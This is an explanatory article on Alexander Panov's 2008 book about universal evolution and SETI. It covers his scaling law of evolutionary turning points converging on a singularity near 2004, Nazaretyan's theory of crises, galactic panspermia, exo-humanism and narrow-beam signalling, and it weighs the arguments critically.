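# Alexander Panov's book "Universal Evolution and the Problem of Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence"

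## The book, its author and the ideas it builds on

*Universal Evolution and the Problem of Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (in Russian, *Универсальная эволюция и проблема поиска внеземного разума (SETI)*) is a 2008 monograph by Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University. Panov uses the history of life to approach the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly means looking for artificial signals from space. He argues that evolution on Earth, first biological and then social, has sped up according to a single rule for about four billion years, and that this rule cannot hold much beyond the present. What happens to a civilisation at that point should then determine what sort of civilisations we might hear from.

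The Moscow publisher LKI, part of the URSS group, issued the book in 2008 as a 208-page paperback in its series "Synergetics in the Humanities". Synergetics is the study of self-organisation, in which order arises in a system without anyone imposing it. Lev Gindilis, an astronomer at the Sternberg Astronomical Institute in Moscow, wrote the afterword. There is no sign of a later edition. The reading list for Panov's university course, *Проблема поиска внеземного разума* ("The Problem of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence"), still cites the 2008 printing, although the course covers the interstellar object 'Oumuamua, which was discovered in late 2017.

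The book belongs to a Russian tradition of studying extraterrestrial civilisations that Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, trace back to the end of the nineteenth century. They date the modern period from the early 1960s and treat Iosif Shklovsky's *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962) as its founding work.

Panov came to SETI late and from another field. His lecture slides, *Проблема SETI* (2020), give his affiliation as the university's Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics. In *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* (2019), an obituary of the psychologist Akop Nazaretyan, Panov recalls taking up SETI in 2002 and then reading Nazaretyan's 2001 book on crises of civilisation. He writes that it was "as if a veil had fallen from my eyes", and that he then felt like an idiot for not having seen it all before. The two became close and influenced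 each other.

Panov first worked out much of the argument in articles. He presented his calculation of the acceleration at a Sternberg Institute seminar in November 2003 and followed it with two articles in 2005, "The Singular Point of History" and a two-part piece on whether the planetary cycle of evolution is coming to an end. "Invariants of Universal Evolution and Evolution in the Multiverse" came out in a philosophy journal in 2006 and again as a chapter in the Institute of Philosophy's *Универсальный эволюционизм и глобальные проблемы* (2007) ("Universal Evolutionism and Global Problems"). At least some of that chapter went into the book, since the lines Frolov quotes from the book in *Антропное управление каузальными процессами для «Переквантования реальности»* match the chapter almost word for word.

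### Universal evolution

Universal evolution is the view that cosmic, biological and social change form one continuous process with common regularities. English-language authors call much the same project Big History. According to Nazaretyan's chapter in the 2007 volume, scholars in the Americas, Australia, Western Europe and Russia arrived at it separately between the 1970s and the 1990s. Two scientific advances had made this possible: cosmologists had shown that the universe has a history, and physicists had found ways in which open systems can draw on their surroundings to move away from equilibrium and stay there.

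Panov defines evolution broadly, as the spontaneous self-organisation of matter from simple forms to more complex ones. On this definition, evolution began in the first moments after the Big Bang, and Darwinian evolution is one case of it. Quarks joined into protons and neutrons, which formed light nuclei, and the nuclei combined with electrons to form atoms. Gas gathered around clumps of dark matter to make galaxies, stars formed in the galaxies, and the stars made the heavy elements from which planets like the Earth could form. Cells without nuclei appeared next, followed by cells with nuclei, many-celled animals, nervous systems and finally mind.

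Panov argues that the stages form one process, not just a sequence, because certain features, which he calls invariants, persist through every stage. One is conservatism, the principle that evolution can only work with what already exists, so each level uses the products of the level before. Biologists can check this idea against the cell, where many biochemical mechanisms are more complicated than they need to be. Conservatism explains the extra complexity, since the parts for a simpler version were not available.

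Another invariant concerns entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which cannot fall overall. Each step of evolution therefore pairs a process that builds order with one that sheds disorder into the surroundings. Describing where a free electron and a free proton are and how they move takes twelve numbers. Once they bind into a hydrogen atom, six are enough, and the entropy of the pair drops, but the light given off carries away more entropy than the pair lost. An animal does the same when it builds its body out of food and gives off heat and waste. The second law of thermodynamics guarantees this pattern for anything that builds order, so Panov is right that it holds everywhere, but it does little to show that cosmic and social history are one process. Panov adds a further invariant, additivity, which means that old levels survive and keep working under the new ones, as bacteria still do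 in the food chains of the biosphere.

The chapter's more distinctive claim is that evolution has two "arms". The first, from the hot plasma of the early universe to the stars, slowed over time and needed no outside source of energy. The second, from the chemistry that preceded life to the human mind, has sped up over time and depends on a constant supply of energy, such as light or food. Within each arm, later structures physically contain earlier ones, as atoms contain protons. The link between the arms is different, because heavy elements needed stars to form but do not need them to continue existing.

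That joint also depends on an apparent accident. Stars make carbon by fusing a helium nucleus with a very short-lived beryllium nucleus. This works because carbon has an excited state at almost exactly the right energy, 7.65 million electronvolts above its lowest state. Panov argues that without this excited state there would be no heavy elements and no life. He then wonders whether humanity is now at the end of the second arm and the start of a third, and whether it is up to us to make the next joint. He calls this pure speculation.

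The wider programme of universal evolutionism was still taking shape when Panov wrote, according to the editors of the 2007 volume. In their preface, they describe visible gaps at the origin of life and the origin of mind, and present the collection as a summary of arguments on both sides.

### One evolution among many

The carbon level is one of many features of physics that seem to have been set just right for complexity. Atoms could not exist if the masses of the proton, neutron and electron were slightly different, and galaxies could not exist with too little dark matter. It looks as though something selected our set of constants from a range of possible ones, but Panov asks what there was to select from if there is only one universe.

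His answer is the multiverse, made up of many "local universes" with different constants and perhaps different numbers of dimensions. Physicists have reached the idea by several routes. Applying quantum theory to the universe as a whole yields many parallel histories. In one version of inflation theory, new universes keep budding off from old ones. String theory suggests how the constants could vary, and by one estimate allows some 10⁵⁰⁰ types of universe. Panov grants that the multiverse is a hypothesis, but he thinks observations have begun to bear on it.

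The evolution that led to us may be one of many, most of which probably stop long before anything complex appears. The book takes up the chapter's question of where ours stands among them.

A familiar reply is the anthropic principle: we see a universe fit for observers because in any other there would be nobody to look. Panov accepts this as part of an explanation but doubts that it is the whole one. His counterexample is the density of matter. If the density one second into the expansion had been ten per cent above a certain critical value, the universe would have collapsed within tens of seconds. If it had been ten per cent below, matter would have thinned out too fast for stars or galaxies to form. On the anthropic account, the right value would be a matter of luck. But inflation, a very early burst of rapid expansion, turned out to push the density to the critical value by itself, and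 anyone satisfied with the anthropic answer would have stopped looking before finding this mechanism.

Panov also uses the multiverse to argue against treating mind as the highest form of matter. He takes the number of local universes to be practically infinite, so anything that has a chance of happening happens infinitely often. If there can be forms of matter that relate to mind as mind relates to living tissue, then they exist somewhere. The argument is valid, but both premises are open to doubt, and the conclusion doesn't establish whether such forms exist in our own universe.

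A last question is whether the universes in the ensemble affect one another. Panov's most sober example comes from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed that new universes form inside black holes, with physical constants slightly different from those of the parent universe. After many generations, the most common kind of universe would be the kind that produces the most new ones, and Smolin gives reasons why it might resemble ours.

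### The Fermi paradox

SETI has its own puzzle, which goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, quoted by Ćirković (2005) as asking "Where is Everybody?" The Galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. Panov's slides list 4,214 known planets in 3,123 systems as of mid-March 2020. If even a few planets produced technological civilisations, some of those civilisations should have had a head start on us of hundreds of millions of years. A ship travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Yet astronomers have found no visitors, no signals and no signs of engineering among the stars.

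Most explanations of why we see no other civilisations make them rare, short-lived or unwilling to travel. Panov first asks what an advanced civilisation would look like and why we would not see it. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, an English article on the same theme, he traces the work back to a question about SETI, and the 2007 chapter shows why the theory of evolution is relevant. Human radio technology is barely a century old, so almost any civilisation within our reach would be older than ours. If the second arm of evolution ends at about our stage, that civilisation has already entered a third arm, of which we have no experience. Panov doubts that "civilisation" would be the right word for it.

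A deliberately crude model shows how far off our expectations could be. In it, many civilisations in one galaxy are hundreds of parsecs apart (a parsec is a little over three light years). None can wait for a reply, so each sends messages without expecting one, and reworks and passes on whatever it receives. A process could develop across the network that no civilisation understood or controlled, because the finite speed of light would prevent any of them from gathering the necessary information in one place. This process would shape what every civilisation did, without any will or purpose behind it. Panov suggests that we might see the workings of forms above mind simply as facts of nature.

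That would explain the silence. But if traces of advanced life can be mistaken for natural phenomena, finding nothing does not count against the idea, and the idea gives astronomers no particular place to point a telescope. To be useful to SETI, the theory must include a definite claim about what lies past the end of the second arm. For that, Panov needs an explanation of what drives the second arm, which he takes from Nazaretyan.

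### Nazaretyan's theory of crises

Nazaretyan, a psychologist by training who died in 2019, began by asking how nature could have produced the human psyche despite the second law of thermodynamics. He thought natural selection was only part of the answer. Selection favours the better adapted, which need not be more complex, so it does not fully explain why life and society have so often moved towards complexity.

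His explanation is what he called an endo-exogenous crisis, which reaches a system from outside but is caused by the system itself. An organism or a society sustains itself by taking energy and order from its surroundings and leaving disorder behind. It expands while resources are plentiful, and eventually damages its surroundings so much that its established way of living starts to harm it. It can then decline, collapse, or find a more elaborate way of living, still further from equilibrium. The systems that find such a way carry evolution forward.

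Panov's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Their way of life ran into an almost planet-wide crisis, and farming, which began some 10,000 years ago, saved them from dying out. In the 2007 chapter he compares this with an upheaval in the biosphere that he dates to 1.5 billion years ago, and finds much the same mechanism at work with different participants.

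In human history, the crisis usually arises because technology gives people more power to kill one another and wreck their environment. A society lasts only if its cultural restraints grow along with its tools. Nazaretyan called this the law of techno-humanitarian balance, though he sometimes called it a hypothesis. For example, after people learned to work iron, wars grew so bloody that Panov counts the result among the global crises. On this view, morality is a product of evolution and changes as technology does.

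In support of the hypothesis, Nazaretyan calculated that the share of the population that dies by violence has not risen over the millennia and has tended to fall, even as weapons have become deadlier and people have lived closer together. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but other causes, such as stronger states, could also produce it. The argument also risks being circular, because if a society's collapse is the only evidence that it lacked restraint, the hypothesis cannot be disproved. Testing it requires a measure of restraint that does not depend on knowing whether the society collapsed.

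Nazaretyan proposed the rule of excess variety to explain where the solutions come from. A system in crisis has no time to invent a remedy from nothing, so it draws on a reserve of traits and practices that were useless, or even mildly harmful, while things went well. His example was *Homo habilis*, an early toolmaking relative of ours. Stone tools had made these creatures too dangerous to each other for their instincts to hold in check. Nazaretyan supposed that a single band survived, one whose overdeveloped imagination had given it a neurotic fear of the dead. The fear curbed killing within the band and led its members to care for the sick and wounded. No fossil can record such a fear, so the story remains a conjecture, but it illustrates the rule's requirement that the saving trait exist before anyone has a use for it. A more varied system therefore has a better chance of surviving its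 next crisis.

Each solution to a crisis eventually produces another crisis, because a more complex system does more work to maintain itself and so puts more strain on its surroundings. Farming, for example, resolved the hunters' crisis but thousands of years later brought on the agricultural crisis of the late Middle Ages. Nazaretyan called this the law of delayed dysfunction. By this law, history is a chain of crises, and Panov's law of acceleration is based on the intervals between them.

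It also connects the theory to SETI. In the past, a society could destroy itself while others carried on, and selection worked among societies. Crises now reach the whole planet, and Earth has no second civilisation to carry on if this one fails. Nazaretyan concluded that selection now works among civilisations on different worlds. Only some will survive a crisis like ours, and nothing guarantees that success is common.

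## The argument that evolution accelerates towards a limit

Panov dated the crises in Nazaretyan's chain and looked for a mathematical rule in the intervals between them. He presented the result in English three years before the book, in a short paper, *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005).

### The turning points

Panov calls each turning point a biospheric revolution or, in a term from physics, a phase transition. Each begins with a crisis and resolves it by making a new form of life or society dominant. In the first such crisis after life began, cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which poisoned the previously dominant microbes. Organisms that could use oxygen, many of them with more complex cells, took over. Panov counts civilisation as a late part of the biosphere, so the same list continues from apes to stone tools to steam engines.

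Panov admits that there is no exact method for choosing the events, and offers his list as a hypothesis for discussion. To choose them, he looked for the signs of crisis that Nazaretyan described. The biological events come from the literature on fossils, and the human ones follow the periods into which the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza divided the past. The paper lists nineteen events, numbered from zero. According to Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Panov added a twentieth, dated 1991, in a Russian article published the same year as the paper.

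| No. | Turning point | Panov's date | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | – |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 2.7 |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion of animal life | 570 million years ago | 2.6 |
| 3 | Reptiles lead on land | 235 million years ago | 2.4 |
| 4 | Mammals succeed the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 3.6 |
| 5 | Apes diversify | 24 million years ago | 2.8 |
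| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million years ago | 5.3 |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 2.6 |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 years ago | 2.5 |
| 9 | Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 1.8 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burial of the dead | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 3.2 |
| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic: advanced hunting gear, art | 40,000 years ago | 3.1 |
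| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 3.8 |
| 13 | States and writing | 4000–3000 BC | 1.9 |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, new religions and philosophies | 750 BC | 2.0 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1.8 |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 3.0 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830 | 2.9 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 3.2 |
| 19 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | 4.2 |

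The last column is calculated from Panov's dates, using the middle of each range. It compares how long before 2004 each event happened with the same figure for the previous event. The choice of 2004 is explained below.

Some entries fit the definition better than others. The oxygen crisis has both a disaster and a successor, but for fire and the symmetrical stone tools, Panov's paper names a new skill and no crisis. The end of the dinosaurs fits poorly because most scientists attribute it to an asteroid, while Nazaretyan's theory is about crises that living systems bring on themselves.

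### The scaling law

The intervals in the list get shorter, from billions of years to decades. Panov's claim is that they do so in a regular way. He supposes that there is a date, t*, towards which the whole sequence converges, and that the time left before t* shrinks by the same factor, α, at every step. If T is the time from the origin of life to t*, the date of turning point number n is

t(n) = t* − T/αⁿ

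To test the idea, Panov plotted the time from each turning point to t*, on a logarithmic scale, against the turning point's number. If the law holds, the points lie on a straight line whose slope gives α. He fitted α, t* and T to his list of turning points and obtained α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

The first and last events on the list are enough for a rough check. Life began 4 billion years before 2004, and the information revolution came eighteen steps later, 54 years before 2004. The time remaining until 2004 shrank by a factor of about 74 million, or an average factor of 2.74 per step (the eighteenth root of 74 million).

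Dividing 54 years by 2.74 leaves about 20 years before t*, which puts the next turning point in 1984. The next two fall in 1997 and 2001, and by the last months of 2003 the turning points are only weeks apart. The sequence cannot continue indefinitely, because the formula places infinitely many turning points before 2004 and none after it. Panov calls t* the singularity of evolution.

A sequence of this kind is scale-invariant, meaning that one part matches another when stretched by the right amount. The spacing of events in human history would then follow the same pattern as the spacing in the history of life, on a shorter timescale.

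The real list only roughly follows the rule. The factor between neighbouring events varies from 1.8 to 5.3, and some events, including the first hominids and the start of farming, are about half as old as they would be on a line joining the two ends of the list. That is a modest error on a scale from billions of years to decades, and Panov reasonably calls the fit a good approximation. He also says any date could move by up to 30 per cent without harming the analysis.

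The number of events affects α more. If Panov had found twenty-four steps between the same two endpoints, α would have been about 2.1. α therefore depends on how finely he divides history, and he has no exact method for deciding that.

The last few entries in the list largely determine the date of the singularity, t*, although the law as a whole covers four billion years. Moving t* by fifteen years makes a large difference to the 54 years after 1950, a small one to the 504 years after 1500, and no detectable difference to the time since the dinosaurs. α doesn't help to fix the date either, because the two ends of the list would still give an α of 2.64 if t* were 2050.

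Panov cites earlier estimates as support. In 1996 Graeme Snooks, an Australian economic historian, proposed a factor of 3 for the acceleration of life. Kapitza proposed 2.5 to 3 for human evolution, and Diakonov wrote of a "singularity of history" in the near future. Panov's human events follow Kapitza's and Diakonov's periods, so his agreement with them is weaker support than agreement with independent estimates would be.

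### A hyperbola, not an exponential

Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in equal periods of time, would not produce a singularity. If the pace of evolution doubled every thousand years, it would become enormous, but it would still be finite at every future date.

Panov's law works differently, because the length of each phase depends on how much time is left. Subtracting one date in the formula from the next gives

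length of a phase = (1 − 1/α) × (t* − t)

where t is the date on which the phase begins. With α at 2.7, the phase uses up about 63 per cent of the remaining time. A phase that starts 1,000 years before t* lasts about 630 years, and one that starts 100 years before t* lasts about 63. The rate of change, in phases per year, is one divided by the length of a phase:

rate ≈ 1.6/(t* − t)

This is a hyperbola. The rate doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles between 1,000 and 500 years before t*, again by 250 years before, and again by 125. The formula reaches infinity at t*, a definite date. Korotayev describes the difference from exponential growth in terms of feedback. When the rate of a hyperbolic process doubles, the speed at which that rate is rising quadruples, whereas in an exponential process it only doubles.

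Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse here because Panov's law also contains an exponential, and he writes of an "exponential scale of time". The time left before t* falls exponentially with the number of turning points. But the turning points get closer together in time, so the rate of change per year grows hyperbolically.

The length of a phase can be measured only once the next one has begun. If the event of 1991 marks the start of the next phase, the phase that began in 1950 lasted 41 years. The formula gives 34 years, with α = 2.74 and t* = 2004.

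### The attractor and the crisis of crises

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or path to which a system returns after a disturbance. Panov calls the straight line on his graph the "scale invariant attractor" of evolution because events have stayed close to it. His list shows some sign of a return to the line. The first hominids appeared later than the rule predicts, and the three smaller factors that followed brought the sequence back near the line by 400,000 years ago. Something similar happened after the start of farming. But dating errors would also produce this pattern, because dating one event too late makes the factor before it too large and the factor after it too small.

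It is also unclear what would keep evolution on the line. Nazaretyan's theory explains why one crisis leads to another, but not how long the next one should take to arrive. Panov gives some weight to a theory of Snooks's, in which the products of each stage of life or technology become the materials of the next. That is a reason to expect acceleration, but as Panov acknowledges, nobody can calculate α from it. He describes his law as a summary of observed facts, unfit for serious prediction of the far future.

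On this view the singularity is a mathematical artefact, since no real quantity can become infinite. But Panov does predict that near t*, a law that has held for four billion years must give way to another. Each turning point is a response to a crisis, so crises become more frequent as the phases shorten. In his later article on post-singular civilisations, Panov calls the result "a crisis of crises". An article in Nueva Región takes the phrase to mean that the attractor itself is now in crisis, so history must take a new course.

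Panov also calls this the crisis of the planetary cycle. The planetary cycle is the whole accelerating stage of evolution on Earth. The name comes from a 2005 Russian text that *Self-similar Attractors of the Historical Process* cites as "Crisis of the Planetary Cycle of Universal History".

The crisis need not fall in a single year. Under the law, the phase starting in 1984 would have lasted only about twelve years. If remaking a civilisation takes at least a generation, the law had to fail as early as the 1980s. In the later article, Panov describes the singularity as a period covering roughly the first half of the twenty-first century. Nazaretyan, in *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, expects a decisive branching of history near the middle of the century.

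The longer period makes the claim harder to test, because the margin of error around 2004 ended in 2019, while a crisis lasting until 2050 could still be under way. The later article also uses the same nineteen events, the last of them in 1950, and adds none for 1997 or 2001. Their absence would be expected whether the law has already broken down or never held.

### Running the law backwards

Panov also applies the law to the time before life. He argues that simpler systems evolve more slowly, so the chemistry that led to the first cells, which was simpler than any cell, should have evolved more slowly than cells did. The first phase of life, up to the oxygen crisis, lasted 2.5 billion years. Multiplying that by 2.67 gives 6.7 billion years for the chemical phase before it, and extending the fitted line gives about 5.5 billion. Panov estimates that the chemical phase lasted 5 to 7 billion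 years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by the estimate Panov uses, chemistry on Earth had less than 200 million years to produce life. He concludes that the chemistry took place on planets of much older stars, and that life reached the Earth by panspermia, the natural transfer of life between worlds. Six billion years before life began on Earth is ten billion years ago, about when the disc of the Galaxy formed. The disc contains the stars with enough heavy elements to have planets like ours. If this is right, the Earth may be near the front of evolution in the Galaxy.

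Much of the argument depends on extending the line back one step, to the chemical phase. The line cannot be extended back two steps, because the phase before the chemical one would have lasted roughly 15 to 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. The law must therefore have started to apply at some point, which could have been the origin of life. The geochemist Erik Galimov, who also treats chemical and biological evolution as one process, thought the chemical stage might have taken only a few million years. In his chapter of Dumas and Panov's *Third IAA Symposium on Searching for Life Signature* (2015), Panov calls his own estimate a conjecture, not a proof.

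### A Galaxy-wide origin of life

If living things can travel between stars, the chemical products that came before them should travel more easily, since they are less sensitive to cold, vacuum and radiation. Panov explains how this might work in a 2014 article replying to two biologists. Meteorites knock pieces of rock off a planet, and the pieces carry its chemical products into space. Some reach comets, whose loose cores shield them from radiation. A cloud of this material builds up around the star, and when another star passes close by, that star's planets pick some up. A successful chemical system would spread over a new planet within thousands of years or less, and that planet would then become a source too.

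The process would spread through the Galaxy like an epidemic, at about the speed at which stars move relative to one another, some 30 kilometres per second. Panov simulated it by treating each place the wave reached as the centre of a new wave. The Galaxy's rotation helps by stretching out the affected region, because stars at different distances from the centre take different times to orbit it. In the simulation, the wave covered 70 per cent of the Galaxy in about 300 million years and nearly all of it in about 430 million. These figures depend on the untested assumption that the material survives the journey and takes hold wherever it lands.

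Chemical evolution would take billions of years, but its products would spread in a few hundred million, so no planet's chemistry could develop on its own for long. Whenever a better chemical system appeared, such as a stable set of reactions that produce more of themselves, it would spread and displace weaker ones. Natural selection would work across the Galaxy before there was any life. Life would then appear on all suitable planets at nearly the same time, and any planet that became habitable later would receive life from space before it could produce its own. Panov thinks this may be why life appeared so soon after the Earth had liquid water.

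Exchange could also speed up the process. With about a billion planets taking part, a lucky step on any one of them would benefit all the others, so each step would be about a billion times more likely than on a single planet. Panov credits this idea to a colleague, G. A. Skorobogatov.

But the speed-up undermines the original calculation. In the 2005 version, slow chemistry filled the six billion years between the formation of the disc and the start of life on Earth. *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-consistent Galaxy Origin of Life* (Panov, 2011) raised the time this chemistry would naturally take on a single planet to perhaps ten billion years, and in the 2014 article Panov suggests that it may take far longer than even the oldest planets have existed. Exchange between planets then has to shorten the process. If it does, the process did not take the time that the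 law gives, and the match with the age of the disc is no longer evidence for the law. Panov kept the hypothesis and published the paper again under the same title in 2017.

The biologists raised more general objections. A. V. Markov observed that many scientists reject an origin elsewhere because the simplest assumption is that life began on Earth, the only place where we know it exists. Panov replied that simplicity is a poor guide. One cosmological argument holds that space is so vast that a first living molecule must have assembled somewhere by pure chance, without chemical evolution. This explanation is even simpler, but it would almost certainly mean that life came to Earth from elsewhere. N. N. Iordansky objected that panspermia only moves the problem to another place. Panov has a stronger answer to this objection, because selection among a billion connected planets is a different mechanism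 from chemistry on one planet.

The hypothesis predicts that life throughout the Galaxy shares one chemical basis and one chirality, or handedness. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. Finding right-handed life on an Earthlike planet would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, although Panov allows that very different environments might have their own kinds of life. Finding left-handed life would support it less strongly, because a single chance origin followed by panspermia would give the same result.

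If a shared origin meant that life began across the Galaxy at nearly the same time, and Earth was among the first planets to produce a civilisation, few other civilisations would be billions of years older than ours. But evolution that ran one per cent faster over four billion years would still put a civilisation about forty million years ahead of us.

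## The argument about other civilisations and the search for them

Panov uses the singularity to work out what kind of civilisation we could ever hear from. In his 2015 article on post-singular civilisations, he starts by assuming that wherever life produces intelligence, evolution speeds up as it has on Earth and runs into the same kind of limit. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, which nobody can check because Earth is the only known case.

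Panov then argues that if other civilisations are like ours, they reach their singularity within decades of learning to transmit and send very little before then, so we have almost no chance of detecting one at that stage. Any civilisation we detect will almost certainly be post-singular, meaning it has survived its singularity.

This step also depends on some civilisations surviving and then lasting a long time. Suppose that each spends a century in the early stage and that survivors continue for 10,000 years. If all of them survive, post-singular civilisations outnumber young ones by a hundred to one. If only one in a thousand survives, young ones are ten times as common, and the Galaxy is quiet because most civilisations die before they have transmitted much. Panov leaves the odds of survival open and asks what the survivors must be like.

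### Exo-humanism

Panov applies Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance to civilisations near the singularity. Their tools can wreck a whole planet, so those that survive must have strengthened their restraints quickly and greatly. They must deter aggression, or they will destroy themselves fighting over shrinking resources with ever deadlier weapons. They must also limit consumption, and their companies and states must put the planet's interests ahead of their own, because only common effort can overcome crises on this scale. Concern for the environment must become a social instinct.

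Panov calls this change humanisation, but he defines humanism broadly, as any cultural restriction on destructive technology. The definition includes courts, fines and prisons as well as moral principles, so a harsh police state could meet it.

Exo-humanism is the further claim that these restraints will extend to the cosmos and to other forms of life. Panov sees early signs of it on Earth. Engineers sterilise spacecraft bound for Mars, and in 2003 NASA destroyed its Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that microbes from Earth could not reach Europa, a moon that might have life. When NASA planned to fire a projectile into the comet Tempel 1, many astronomers objected, and a Russian woman, Marina Bai, sued the agency in a Moscow court for moral damages. She lost, but Panov takes the sympathy of professionals as a sign that large engineering projects in space would meet fierce opposition.

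These examples are weak evidence, because the restraint required so little sacrifice. Sterilising a probe also protects the experiment, since scientists could mistake microbes from Earth for Martian ones. The examples don't show how a civilisation would treat other life if that life had something the civilisation badly wanted.

Panov also argues that a society with strong internal restraints could not be "primitively aggressive" towards outsiders. This does not follow on his broad definition, because laws that protect a society's members need not protect anyone else. In slides for a 2010 talk at the Sternberg Institute, he says the case that advanced aliens are not dangerous is very well founded but not finally proved. He claims only that if post-singular civilisations exist, they must be exo-humanistic, not that humanity will survive.

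### Little expansion and narrow beams

Panov thinks a civilisation that is short of resources would have too little time to get more from space. The crisis comes within decades of the first rockets, and in that time no civilisation could build up cheap, clean and heavy traffic even to low orbit. He recalls forecasts from the 1970s of a space station for 25 to 100 people and an orbital solar power station weighing 9,570 tonnes. Nobody has built either. The forecasters had assumed that space technology would keep advancing at its mid-century pace.

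A civilisation that survives must therefore first learn to live on its own planet's resources, which Panov calls intensive development. He grants that it might expand much later, but says this is hard to forecast and confines his argument to the intensive phase. This is a serious limit because many civilisations could be millions of years older than ours, and a shortage of time cannot keep them from expanding for that long. Only exo-humanism could, and it would have to do so in almost every case.

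A civilisation that does not expand has limited energy, and its energy determines what kind of signal it can send. According to Gindilis and Gurvits, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, a former student of Shklovsky's, divided civilisations into three types in 1964. In the version on Panov's 2020 slides, Type I controls energy on the scale of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Panov's post-singular civilisations belong to Type I.

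Sending a signal in all directions would take far more energy than they could supply. Soviet astronomers who monitored the whole sky in the early 1970s could have detected such a signal from a kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years) away if each pulse carried 1.5 × 10²⁶ joules. According to the slides, that equals 200,000 years of human energy use. A narrow beam would need about a millionth as much energy.

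A narrow beam reaches only the star it points at, so keeping a one-megawatt beam on each of a million stars would take a terawatt. Panov thinks a sender should aim for a billion stars, which would take a thousand terawatts, roughly forty times what humanity uses. The sender would therefore have to sweep its beams from star to star, and each star would receive a short signal at an unpredictable time. An astronomer who listens to one star for a few minutes and detects no signal has learned almost nothing about whether anyone there is transmitting.

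Panov answers the Fermi paradox by arguing that civilisations may be common, but their beams rarely reach us, and we are rarely listening when they do. In his slides he concludes, with question marks, that there are no Type II or III civilisations within about a kiloparsec, and that we have learned nothing about Type I civilisations from searches so far. His answer explains the absence of signals better than the absence of visitors, because a single expanding civilisation could have reached us by now.

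### The information crisis

So far Panov has given no reason for civilisations to transmit. He finds one in the future of science, by which he means knowledge gained through repeatable experiments and logical deduction.

For a long time the numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries doubled every 10 to 15 years. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem argued in *Summa Technologiae*, which Panov dates to 1963, that this growth would end between 1990 and 2030, and he called the result the information crisis. Lem said that at that rate everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. His arithmetic was wrong, because fifty years of such growth multiplies the number of scientists by 10 to 32, so at least one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist. But he was right that the growth could not last, and Panov notes that it has already slowed.

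Panov expects the rate of discovery to fall, mainly because of cost. Once scientists have solved the easier problems, each new result takes more people and larger equipment. A civilisation living on fixed resources can at best hold its science budget steady, so it will get fewer results. In 1993, for example, the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Ethical limits also slow research, as with the opposition to human cloning and genetically modified crops, and they should tighten as a civilisation becomes more restrained.

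Another cause is the belief that science has little left to discover. Panov sees no serious grounds for this belief, but thinks it can do damage even if false. When discoveries become rarer, the public loses interest, governments cut funding, and discoveries become rarer still. The decline could then become so fast that many of the people involved would not have time to understand it. Panov published a mathematical model of this feedback in 2009.

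His evidence shows slower growth in science, not a fall in results. The feedback could also be weaker than he fears, since governments pay for research into diseases and weapons whether or not the public finds it exciting.

Panov thinks the loss of science would endanger civilisation. He accepts, as an unproven hypothesis, that a civilisation with no way left to learn will come to an end. Older ways of seeking knowledge, such as philosophy, religion and art, each held the leading role before science, and he doubts that any of them can regain it. By Nazaretyan's rule of excess variety, science's replacement should come from a practice that already exists but matters little, as science did in the ancient world. Panov thinks the search for extraterrestrial intelligence could be such a practice, though he allows that there are many other possible solutions.

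### Exo-science

Contact would bring new knowledge to a civilisation that is confined to its planet and running out of discoveries, and would let it expand, in a sense, through information instead of travel. A single message would also prove that others had survived the crisis, and a record of their histories might help this one avoid their mistakes.

Messages can be received only if some civilisation sends them, but in 1986 the Soviet astrophysicist Viktor Shvartsman pointed out that senders learn nothing new from transmitting, and asked what their purpose could be. Panov answers that exo-humanism would oblige a civilisation to help others, and that the work would also help keep the sender stable. The simplest way to enrich a message is to pass on everything one has received, including what is known of civilisations that have died out. A typical transmission might then carry information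 from millions of civilisations, a collection Panov calls an exo-bank.

Panov expects an exo-bank to contain mostly biology, history, literature, art and religion, with little physics or mathematics. Only civilisations already near the information crisis would search hard enough to find an exo-bank, and they would know most of the physics in it. Exceptions would include the distances to remote quasars, which astronomers could measure better by combining observations from widely separated stars. The physicist Philip Morrison made a similar prediction at the 1971 conference in Byurakan, Armenia, arguing that any long-lived society could solve most scientific problems more easily than it could decode another society's answers.

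Panov calls the work of understanding an exo-bank "exo-science". An opening message in simple mathematics would explain how to find the rest, but most of the material would depend on ideas that the reader did not share. B. N. Panovkin, another Soviet writer on SETI, had argued that no algorithm could match up the concepts of two civilisations, even if they could talk to each other. Panov replies that people could guess a meaning for one fragment, test it on others and keep it if it worked, much as scientists test a hypothesis.

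The result could be wrong because the reader misunderstood the text or because the text is false. Further reading can expose a misunderstanding, but in many cases nobody could check whether the senders' statements were true. Panov accepts that readers would have to believe some statements without verifying them.

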